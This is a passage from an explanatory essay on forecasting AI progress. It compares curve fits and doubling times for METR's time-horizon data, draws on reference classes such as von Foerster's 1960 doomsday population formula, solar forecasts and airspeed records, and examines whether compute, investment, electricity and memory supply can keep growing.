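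New measurements soon exceeded the simpler curve's ceiling. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint. The models released just before and after this curve's midpoint in June 2025 had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, which puts the ceiling at around 200 minutes. METR had already added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, at 289 minutes, but the paper's data stop one model earlier. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, more than three times the ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview followed in May at 16 hours or more.

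METR had meanwhile moved to its larger task suite, which complicates the comparison. If the simple curve's ceiling rises by 55 per cent, as GPT-5's horizon did on the new suite, it becomes a little over five hours, roughly the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview is still far above that. The simple curve's near plateau was wrong, but by less than the headline numbers suggest.

The product of two S-curves remained plausible for longer, because it stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Only results from later models can distinguish the two curves. According to Newsroom America, METR's November 2026 update found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. That is evidence against a sharp halt in the summer of 2026, at least on tasks that a program can check, but it doesn't rule out a gentler slowdown.

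Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and that they were not offering a rigorous forecast of their own. They also called continued exponential growth plausible. Their failed curve is still useful for that purpose, since it shows how a close fit to 15 models can mislead. But their abstract also claims that the data don't support exponential growth even over shorter periods, and the models released in the following months did not support that claim.

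### Four shapes that fit equally well

A more careful comparison fits each curve shape to the same results and scores the fits by the same rule. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted online in 2026, does this with a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Here the AI systems are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. Longer tasks are harder on average, but two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, which METR's own formula leaves out.

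The reanalysis then assumes four paths for ability over time. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic makes the growth accelerate, a power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve levels off. All four predicted results left out of the fit almost equally well. The table gives the dates at which the three unbounded paths reach a 50 per cent horizon of one month, with 95 per cent intervals. The month appears to be a calendar month of about 730 hours, more than four times a working month.

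| Path of ability | Average date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Saturating | almost never | |

The first row alone shows an uncertainty of about 14 months in the date. Changing the path moves the average by ten months among the unbounded curves, and the saturating curve gives "almost never" instead of a date. None of the intervals in the table includes this uncertainty, because each is calculated as if its own path were correct. The intervals are also too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

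The further the curves are extended, the more their forecasts differ. For tasks that would take a person 125 years, a threshold some forecasters associate with fully automated programming, the straight line gives July 2032 and the quadratic gives December 2029. The reanalysis also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimated date barely moved from the initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. Anyone who favours such a curve needs a reason beyond these data, such as a feedback loop.

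METR staff objected that the main analysis began with models from 2023, and that some of the curves would fit earlier models poorly. When the author added the older models, the four curves again scored about the same, although all of them fit poorly around a visible kink in the data near 2024. A line with a break in it might fit better than any smooth curve, but the forecaster would then have to guess when the next break will come.

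Estimates of the 80 per cent horizon differ more sharply. The reanalysis puts it roughly ten times lower than METR does, because a few unusually hard tasks pull down the success rate at every length. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got horizons about twice as high as METR's. One likely reason is that he treated tasks timed by humans separately from those with only an estimated time. Yet within the reanalysis, switching from an average task to a randomly chosen one delays the forecast date for a one-month horizon by only 11 months on the quadratic path and 20 on the straight line. An error in the level only delays the forecast, as a constant gap between benchmarks and real work would, whereas an error in the slope grows every year.

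The slope may also depend on how task difficulty is measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. In the new fit, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises fairly evenly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. On METR's new suite, GPT-4o had a time horizon of about 5 minutes in May 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes in February 2025, so AI crossed most of the easy range in nine months. Some of the acceleration measured since 2024 may be due to how easy that range was, and not to faster progress.

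The online reanalysis found much less curvature and found the even scale adequate. Fithian's version predicts held-out results better than METR's, which favours it but doesn't settle the question. Until that is settled, a change in the doubling time is weaker evidence of a change in AI than it looks.

### Which doubling time?

Even people who agree on an exponential get different doubling times depending on where they start the data. METR's January 2026 update gives about 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 (95 per cent interval 107 to 161), and 89 days for those since 2024. The series from 2019 combines old estimates for the earliest models with new ones for the rest. METR's table gives no interval for the series from 2024, which has the fewest models.

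These numbers vary considerably between analyses. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. In January 2026, with newer models and more long tasks, METR's figure for 2024 and 2025 together was shorter than either of Greenblatt's figures for those years. METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026 that had affected its measurements, so the January figures are slightly out of date.

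Suppose we want to know when AI will have a 50 per cent horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had about 12 hours in February 2026. The number of doublings still needed is

log₂(167/12) = log₂(13.9) ≈ 3.8

Multiplying by 89, 131 or 196 days gives waits of about 338, 498 or 745 days. The middle column of dates below uses these waits. The columns on either side start from the two ends of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, which is 5.3 to 66 hours according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

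| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Starting from 5.3 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | April 2027 | January 2027 | June 2026 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | November 2027 | June 2027 | July 2026 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | October 2028 | February 2028 | October 2026 |

With the same starting point, the choice of window moves the date by 13 months. The corners of the table exaggerate the uncertainty, since the results for neighbouring models make it unlikely that Opus 4.6's true value was 66 hours. But starting from the latest record also introduces bias, because a model often sets a record partly through a measurement that happened to come out high. Opus 4.5 measured 320 minutes about two and a half months earlier. At 131 days per doubling, that would have grown to roughly 8 hours by February, rather than the 12 measured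 for Opus 4.6. Starting from 8 hours moves the date from June to September 2027.

A second-hand report that GPT-6 Astra can finish a working week's task allows a rough check of these projections. If the report refers to a 50 per cent horizon, that horizon was about 40 hours in early September 2026. Growth from 12 hours in February at the three doubling times would give about 62, 37 and 25 hours by that date. The middle projection is closest, but a single figure from a different set of tasks is only weak evidence.

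A long window averages over changes in how companies build AI, while a short one may make a temporary burst look like a lasting rate. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after the January update, argues that the recent pace is such a burst. Companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and they can't keep multiplying it once it takes up a large share of their computing power. The author's best guess was that doublings would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. Even then, two years at the faster pace would have left AI with horizons about ten times longer than the old trend predicted.

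Readers of that essay noticed a different pattern in the 80 per cent horizon, which stagnated after GPT-4, rose quickly with the first reasoning models, and then seemed to return to about its old slope. Opus 4.6, which looked startling on the 50 per cent chart, was almost on the existing trend line at 80 per cent. Noise in the few longest tasks may explain part of that difference, as some METR staff suspected. Someone who finds an acceleration at one success rate should check for it at the other before basing a forecast on it.

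### Rules for fitting a curve

A forecaster should fit at least an exponential, a curve that levels off and one that accelerates, and compare their errors on the same scale, which for time horizons is logarithmic. A curve with more parameters will nearly always fit past data better, so a closer fit is weak evidence for a curve unless it also predicts data points that were not used to fit it.

One way to test that is to hide the most recent models and forecast them. METR's new estimates put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes in February 2025. An exponential through those two points doubles every 174 days and predicts about 178 minutes for November 2025, while a straight line predicts 82. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729, so the linear forecast fails and the exponential one falls just inside the interval. An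 S-curve with a distant ceiling would also pass, so this test doesn't rule it out. A single hidden point is a weak test, so it is better to repeat it from several cut-off dates and compare the curves over the forecast period that matters, because a curve that predicts well three months ahead may do badly at two years.

After fitting the curves, the forecaster should report an interval that covers the choice of shape and window as well as the noise around one line. Such an interval can easily be too narrow, as Cotra's forecast shows. In mid-January 2026 she expected the longest 50 per cent horizon at the end of the year to be 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40. She had considered both the long trend, which gave a little under 20 hours, and the possibility that progress had sped up. By early March she thought the forecast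 much too conservative, even though she did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally.

The exponential fits reach the working month between early 2027 and early 2028, before allowing for measurement error. An accelerating curve would reach it sooner, and a saturating curve might never reach it. A forecast should therefore give both a range of dates if growth continues and the probability that growth stops first. METR's chart can help estimate the range, but estimating the probability requires other evidence.

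## Check how long similar trends have lasted

Forecasters can make a first estimate of how likely growth is to stop by looking at what happened to other steep curves. They call a set of similar past cases a reference class. Choosing the cases is the hard part, because some famous trends broke after somebody extended them, while others continued for decades after experts expected them to flatten.

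### The population curve that reached infinity in 2026

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a cybernetics expert at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had fitted a formula to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

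Here N is the number of people and t is the year. When t reaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, the denominator is zero and N is infinite. The curve typically missed the historical estimates by about 7 per cent.

The formula follows from the assumption that a larger human population grows faster in percentage terms. In most species crowding slows growth, because the animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his students argued that people can communicate and join forces, so a larger population copes better with nature. They assumed that the percentage growth rate rises with a power of the population N, and when they fitted the formula to the data, that power was very close to 1. The yearly increase is then roughly a·N², where a is a constant. Each time the population doubles, its percentage growth rate doubles too, and the next doubling takes half as long. By the formula, the 1960 population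 would double in about 33 years and double again about 17 years later.

The first of those doublings happened on schedule. The mathematician Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was slightly ahead of the formula at the halfway point in 1994. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says population began to fall behind around 1993. In letters to *Science*, mathematicians and demographers called the paper "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", yet for decades its equation predicted population better than most experts did.

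On the predicted day, the world's population was about 8.3 billion, the present figure given in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The formula had predicted that number for 2004.

The slowdown was visible in the growth rate long before it was visible in the population total. According to bzh.life's *«Кінець світу» 13 листопада 2026 року не настав* (2026), world population growth peaked in 1963 at over 2 per cent a year and fell below 1 per cent by 2020. The formula implies growth of about 1.5 per cent in 1963 and 14 per cent in 2020. Because real growth was faster than the formula's in the 1960s, population got ahead of the curve and stayed ahead until the 1990s. In 1987, 24 years after growth had peaked, Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

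Population stopped following the curve because people had fewer children. ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026) lists the usual explanations: family planning, women's education, contraception, the move to cities, and lower child mortality, which meant parents no longer needed many births to be sure that some children survived. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. People kept cooperating and improving their technology, as the model assumed, but better living conditions stopped producing faster population growth, which broke the model's feedback loop.

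Von Foerster and his students recommended cutting the birth rate to about half. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Rocha (2026) says he discussed the paper with von Foerster, who meant it tongue in cheek. According to Rocha, the point was that past data can't predict a system that regulates itself. The exact date also made the fit look more conclusive than it was. The paper gave a margin of 5.5 years either way, but this assumed that the fitted curve was the right one. mokslasplius.lt's *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a doomsday around 2100, with a somewhat larger exponent, also fits the data reasonably well.

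### Solar power and airspeed

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, made the opposite mistake with solar power. The researcher Auke Hoekstra plotted its annual outlooks from 2002 onwards against what the industry installed. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how one of the agency's main scenarios projects that yearly installations will stay at their latest level. A year later, the agency raises the starting point to match the new data and again draws a nearly flat line.

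A forecast of no change is reasonable for a series without a trend, but solar energy grew by 42.5 per cent a year between 1983 and 2013. At that rate, a flat forecast is too low by a factor of almost six after five years. A peer-reviewed check of the agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022, reported by pv magazine, found that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate but those for solar were largely too low.

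Scott Alexander, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, uses Hoekstra's chart to warn against predicting plateaus, and writes that solar deployment grows at the same rate every year. That claim is out of date. RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established* reports figures from the industry body SolarPower Europe showing that yearly installations grew by 85 per cent in 2023, 32 per cent in 2024 and only 12 per cent in 2025. The IEA expects installations to fall from 634 gigawatts in 2025 to 547 in 2026, and to reach only 632 in 2030, according to Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*.

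This time some forecasts were too high. In early 2025, BloombergNEF predicted 753 gigawatts of solar installations for 2026, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026). By the end of November it had cut that to 556. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) attributes most of the latest cut to China, where installations fell by 37 per cent after the government replaced fixed payments with competitive auctions. Several large markets also have more solar power at midday than they can use.

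It is unclear whether solar has reached its plateau. In Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026), the consultancy GlobalData attributes the fall to policy and expects a recovery from 2027. SolarPower Europe forecasts 864 gigawatts of new installations in 2030. The answer also depends on whether we measure yearly installations or total capacity. Yearly installations have dropped, but adding about 550 gigawatts to a stock of roughly 3,000 still increases total capacity by about 18 per cent.

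Airspeed is a clearer example of a trend that stopped. The record rose through several types of engine, beginning with propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each type until it neared its limits, then replaced it with a better one. The last record, set in 1976, is about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Rockets go faster but don't count. Alexander attributes the halt to a physical limit and a lack of will to develop anything better. He thinks a good engineer could have predicted the limit and a good economist could have predicted the lack of will.

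His essay also notes that the United Nations has repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates would level off, and that in many countries they kept falling. This complicates the population story, because the decline in birth rates ended von Foerster's curve, but experts then expected the decline itself to end too soon.

Alexander picked his cases, including the curve by Ge and colleagues, because someone had predicted a plateau too early. Anyone could compile a similar list of people who extended a trend too far. To learn how often each mistake happens, we need a large set of trends chosen without regard to how they ended.

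### Forecast errors for 53 technologies

The best-known test of forecasting technology costs from past trends is Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They collected cost histories for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They then made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, each using only the six most recent years of data available at the time, and compared them with what happened.

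Their model is a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n

where μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. In the more usual model, a straight line with noise around it, costs return to the line after a bad year. In a random walk, the next year starts from wherever the cost has ended up, so the shocks accumulate. To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond take the latest cost and apply the average past change once for every year ahead.

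With m past yearly changes to learn from, the expected squared error τ years ahead is approximately

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated slope. The table gives the typical error, which is the square root of this expression, in multiples of K. The errors are somewhat larger when there are so few data that K is uncertain too.

| Years ahead | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
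|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from 5 yearly changes | 1.1 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Learning from 16 yearly changes | 1.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 6.7 |

The two terms are equal when τ = m. So once the forecast horizon is longer than the period the data cover, uncertainty about the slope becomes the main source of error.

In the tests, forecast errors grew with the number of years ahead much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. A good or bad year tends to follow another of the same kind, and when Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched the data well. Some trends broke, but not sharply or often enough to make forecasting useless. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias. Further out, costs fell slightly more slowly than predicted, though few of the histories were long enough to check.

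A forecast for solar modules (the panels themselves, without installation) shows how imprecise the method can be even with three decades of data. Modules cost 0.82 dollars per watt in 2013, and the price had been falling by about 10 per cent a year, with K = 0.15. From 33 yearly changes, the full formula gives a median of about 15 cents per watt for 2030 and a 95 per cent interval from 2 cents to 1.18 dollars, in 2013 money, so the top of the interval is about 60 times the bottom. It also gives about a 5 per cent chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

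*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on the total number of units the industry had made. In the vast majority of cases, both kinds of forecast missed in the same direction and by a similar amount, so better information about production would probably not have narrowed the range of errors much.

Farmer and Lafond's sample probably makes trends look more durable than they are. They left out 13 technologies, including nuclear power and crude oil, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster in the middle of that record could not have known which ones to leave out. About three quarters of the remaining 53 are chemicals, and the chemical data come from a book published in 1972, so the sample misses any later break in those trends.

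The study also deals with costs, and Farmer and Lafond warn that production is more likely than costs to depart from an exponential. Their own solar forecast is an example. In an appendix, they extended the growth of solar energy and projected that it would supply 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027. Their line reached about 11 per cent by 2025, which was too high. The true share was closer to 4 per cent, since solar supplied about 9 per cent of electricity, and electricity accounts for roughly 40 per cent of energy use. The IEA scenario they used for comparison had solar at 16 per cent of electricity in 2050, which now looks too low.

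### Will a trend last as long again?

Alexander's default assumption, which he calls Lindy's law, is that an unexplained trend will last about as long again as it already has. He dates AI's rapid improvement from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and calculates a 22 per cent chance that it will end within two more years.

The calculation assumes that we look at the trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the trend is a years old, it will last at least s more years when that fraction is below a/(a + s). Therefore

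P(lasts at least s more years) = a/(a + s)

P(ends within s years) = s/(a + s)

With a = 7 and s = 2, the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22 per cent. The median is seven more years, because the chances of ending and surviving are both one half when s = a. The mean is the sum of the chances of survival over all future times. Up to time s that sum is a·ln(1 + s/a), which grows without limit, so the mean is infinite. Alexander writes that we might expect the trend to continue "on average" for another seven years, but that is true only of the median.

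This is an extremely wide Pareto distribution. The 95 per cent interval for the remaining life of a seven-year-old trend runs from about two months to 273 years. The derivation also assumes that we have no idea how long such trends usually last. If we do know, that knowledge is a better basis for the estimate.

The rule does badly on the population curve in 1960. The data covered about 1,960 years, so the rule would have given the trend only a 3 per cent chance of ending by 2026. It does better on solar power. In 2002, after at least 19 years of growth, it would have put the chance of an end within a year at no more than 5 per cent, while the IEA drew a flat line. But neither test is fair, because we chose the moments knowing what came next. If someone applied the rule at regular intervals throughout any trend's life, the forecast "at least as long again" would be right in the first half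 and wrong in the second, so the rule is right half the time by construction.

However, people don't look at trends at regular intervals. Few consult a chart until years of steep growth have made it famous. If most forecasts are made late in a trend's life, the rule will overestimate how much longer the trend will last.

The choice of a starting date matters even more:

| Counting from | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Median end |
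|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, when Alexander dates the first GPT model | 9 years | 18% | 2035 |
| 2019, his start of the "scaling era" | 7 years | 22% | 2033 |
| 2024, when METR's trend became steeper | 2 years | 50% | 2028 |

Alexander calls his own choice somewhat arbitrary. Elsewhere in the essay he says that the clock should start when the trend last changed shape. If METR's trend did steepen in 2024, his rule then gives 50 per cent and not 22. (Fithian's refit of METR's data leaves some doubt about how much of the change was real.)

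The two figures describe different events, though. The pace since 2024 would end if doubling times went back to seven months, or if they became even shorter. The trend since 2019 would end only if AI improved far more slowly than at any time in those seven years. The first could well have a 50 per cent chance and the second 22. A forecaster should therefore say which event the probability refers to, and then choose the start date that matches it. Otherwise an enthusiast can choose an early start date and a sceptic a late one, and both can claim to have followed the rule.

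Arguments of this kind often produce different answers. Scientific American's *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years* describes several different estimates that mathematicians have made of the human species' lifetime from statistics alone.

### Which comparison fits AI

No reference class fits AI well. The technologies Farmer and Lafond studied are the most systematic one available, but METR's time horizon has grown faster than any of them improved. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, halving about every ten months, while the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019. Faster trends in their sample were also noisier, with K rising by about 0.08 for every 0.1 increase in the yearly rate of improvement. If that carries over to AI, forecasts of the horizon will have larger errors than forecasts of solar prices did. The horizon's unit, hours on a changing set of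 tasks, is also less well defined than dollars per watt.

Farmer and Lafond's error formula is still useful for choosing how much past data to use. Someone who relies on the slope since 2024 has about two years of data, so beyond 2028 uncertainty about that slope will be the largest source of forecast error. Farmer and Lafond found that longer windows gave smaller errors, up to the 16 years they tested in detail. That favours METR's 196-day doubling time over its 89-day one for long forecasts, unless the pace changed permanently in 2024.

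AI progress also depends on how many chips companies buy, and in that respect it resembles solar installations more than solar prices. Purchases can fall within a year when a government changes the rules or customers have enough, even while the technology keeps getting cheaper. New training methods have replaced old ones much as new types of aircraft engine did, and progress in aircraft engines continued only as long as someone was willing to pay for the next type.

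Forecasts that AI will speed up its own development have the most in common with the population curve, because they assume the same kind of feedback. The 1960 version of that curve matched nearly two thousand years of earlier data and about three more decades after publication. But anyone who had tracked birth rates, rather than comparing total population with the curve, could have seen the feedback weakening from the late 1960s.

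## Check whether money, chips and power can keep growing

The money, chips, electricity and people that companies put into their models could give early warning of a slowdown in AI, as birth rates did for population. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) reconstructed how much computing power, or compute, OpenAI used for research from 2018 to 2025. This compute grew exponentially, at nearly the same rate as the time horizon. Anyone who extends the time horizon trend to 2030 is therefore also assuming that compute will keep growing, usually without asking who would pay for it.

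### What goes into a better model

AI companies use compute to run experiments, train the finished model and run it for customers. The final training run is the best documented of these uses, but Whitfill and colleagues estimate that it accounts for only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025, and $2.7 billion on compute for running models. Progress also depends on staff, data and algorithmic efficiency, which is how capable a model can be made with a given amount of compute.

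The table's compute growth rates come from Epoch AI publications, including *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and the *AI scaling* page.

| Input | Growth per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs | about 5-fold since 2020 | 4- to 6-fold (90% interval) |
| All compute at OpenAI, including experiments | about 4-fold in 2024 and 2025 | inferred from the power capacity of its data centres |
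| Capacity for running AI agents | 4.6-fold in the latest year | a single year; raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3- to 6-fold | 2- to 37-fold in one estimate |
| Text for training | no comparable rate | public supply may run out between 2026 and 2032 |
| Staff at OpenAI | 1.6-fold | one company only |

Even the first row can be disputed. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forecast posted online, compares the chips used to train GPT-4 with those of a site planned for 2026 and calculates growth by a factor of 3.55 a year.

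Estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary partly because they measure different things. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, cites a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition, and a sixfold fall for recent models across many benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues inferred a 3.5-fold yearly gain from METR's time horizons, with a very wide interval. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen faster, by 9- to 900-fold a year depending on the level. But prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers, and existing abilities can become much cheaper even if new ones remain just as hard to reach.

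For data, the amount left matters more than the growth rate. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, an online discussion, suggests that there may already be too little text for models trained with 2026 compute, and that the shortage will be much worse by 2028 to 2030. Genewein and colleagues think companies may get round the shortage fairly smoothly with data that models generate while practising tasks.

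Genewein and colleagues also combine the main inputs into one number. Each year, compute per dollar improves 1.5-fold, investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold and algorithms improve threefold. The product is about 11, which they round down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute". Rising investment accounts for about 38 per cent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If investment stayed flat and nothing else changed, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year.

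### Seven trillion dollars in 2030

Investment is the easiest input to check, because it can't outgrow the economy for long. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent 410 billion dollars on capital investment in 2025 and planned 725 billion for 2026, a 77 per cent increase, according to the Financial Times. Most of it was for data centres and chips. The table extends that growth rate for four more years.

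| Year | Capital spending | Share of US GDP | Share of world GDP (at most) | Money needed beyond operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.73 trillion | 2% | 0.7% | none |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 4% | 1.3% | $0.4 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 7% | 2.3% | $1.2 trillion |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 12% | 4% | $2.7 trillion |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 21% | 7% | $5.4 trillion |

The GDP shares assume that GDP stays at its 2026 size. They use Epoch AI's figures, in which a trillion dollars is about 3 per cent of US GDP and almost 1 per cent of world GDP. If US GDP instead grew by 5 per cent a year, the 2030 US share would be about 17.5 per cent. Operating cash flow is the money a business brings in before it invests. The last column assumes that the four companies' operating cash flow equals their spending in 2026 and then grows by 23 per cent a year, the recent trend Epoch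 AI found for these four and Oracle.

The figure for 2027 is high but conceivable. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate of up to 1.16 trillion dollars for the large cloud companies. It also reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that their debt will grow by another 400 billion, which almost equals the shortfall in the table. Amazon has already announced that it will spend clearly more in 2027 than this year's 220 billion, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht*.

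The curve first looks implausible in 2028, when the companies would need about 1.2 trillion dollars in outside funding, three times Goldman's forecast for 2027. Their spending would equal 7 per cent of US GDP, whereas all American investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4 per cent in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By 2030, spending could stay on the curve only if AI had already transformed the economy.

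Sceptics have also underestimated AI spending. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from roughly 485 billion dollars in January to about 730 billion in July. Because the January forecast was about a third below the July one, analysts can't rule out further growth in 2028 with much confidence.

### What a slowdown in compute would do to the forecasts

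Whitfill and colleagues assume that a model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency. They also assume that researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, and that compute limits how many they can run. Improvements may get harder to find as algorithms get better. In the long run this gives

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + k × growth of experimental compute)

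where growth means the yearly change in the logarithm. Here γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1 per cent more effective training compute, and k is the percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency that 1 per cent more experimental compute eventually brings. If companies split their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute.

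For example, suppose compute and the horizon both grow 3.3-fold a year, which means the horizon doubles every seven months. If compute growth slows to 1.8-fold a year, the logarithm of compute grows about half as fast, since 1.8 × 1.8 is roughly 3.3. The horizon then doubles about every 14 months.

This slowdown is larger than Genewein and colleagues' multiplication implies, because they treat algorithmic progress as a separate factor that continues when investment stops growing. In Whitfill's model, slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress, because researchers can't expand their experiments as fast. Adding human researchers as a second input changes the result only slightly. Halving compute growth then cuts the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent. But the model assumes that AI researchers can't speed up progress without more compute.

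To test the link between compute and the horizon, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same algorithms, so only compute varies. On logarithmic scales, the relation was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top. They call the evidence limited because it comes from only two families.

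The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported in September 2025, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. AI then reaches a one-month horizon at 50 per cent success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent success, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens at the slower pace. If the flattening at the top is real, the delays grow, and even a one-week horizon at 50 per cent success arrives seven years late instead of two.

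These dates already need revising, because the horizon has grown faster than the seven-month doubling trend that Whitfill and colleagues started from. The exponential fits to METR's newer data reach a working month between early 2027 and early 2028. If these fits are right, AI will pass that milestone before the projected slowdown begins, and the slowdown will mainly delay AI's ability to do tasks that take a person many months or years.

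### Electricity, memory and credit

Epoch AI's older study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* projected that electric power would become the first limit, followed by chip manufacturing. It estimated that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations would be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the largest known run, which was for xAI's Grok 4, released in mid-2025. At fivefold growth a year, companies would reach that size in early 2029, so the trend is slightly ahead of the study's estimate.

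So far builders have found the power. The record power capacity for a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about 38 billion dollars to build, so 7.1 trillion dollars would pay for about 187 of them in 2030 alone. Together they would need six times the peak demand of New York State, which Epoch AI puts at 31 gigawatts. In January 2026, all the world's AI data centres had a combined capacity of only about 31 gigawatts.

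Bigger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using it, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster of chips from about 2030 to about 2035. This hasn't yet stopped the leading companies from rapidly increasing their spending on compute. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that OpenAI's was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold.

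Memory is in short supply. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly, and Epoch AI calculates that it makes up 63 per cent of their component costs, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. Samsung expects the gap between supply and demand to widen in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results*. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of renting compute rose by 30 per cent in four months of 2026, after years of falling by about 30 per cent a year. When chips become more expensive, growth in spending overstates growth in compute. The new computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI.

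The cloud companies are also running out of their own cash. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45 billion more than their operations brought in during the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier they had $36 billion left over. Microsoft still had a surplus. All of them remain profitable and can borrow, but lenders are becoming more cautious about Oracle, the weakest borrower in the group. S&P Global has cut its credit rating to one notch above junk, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*.

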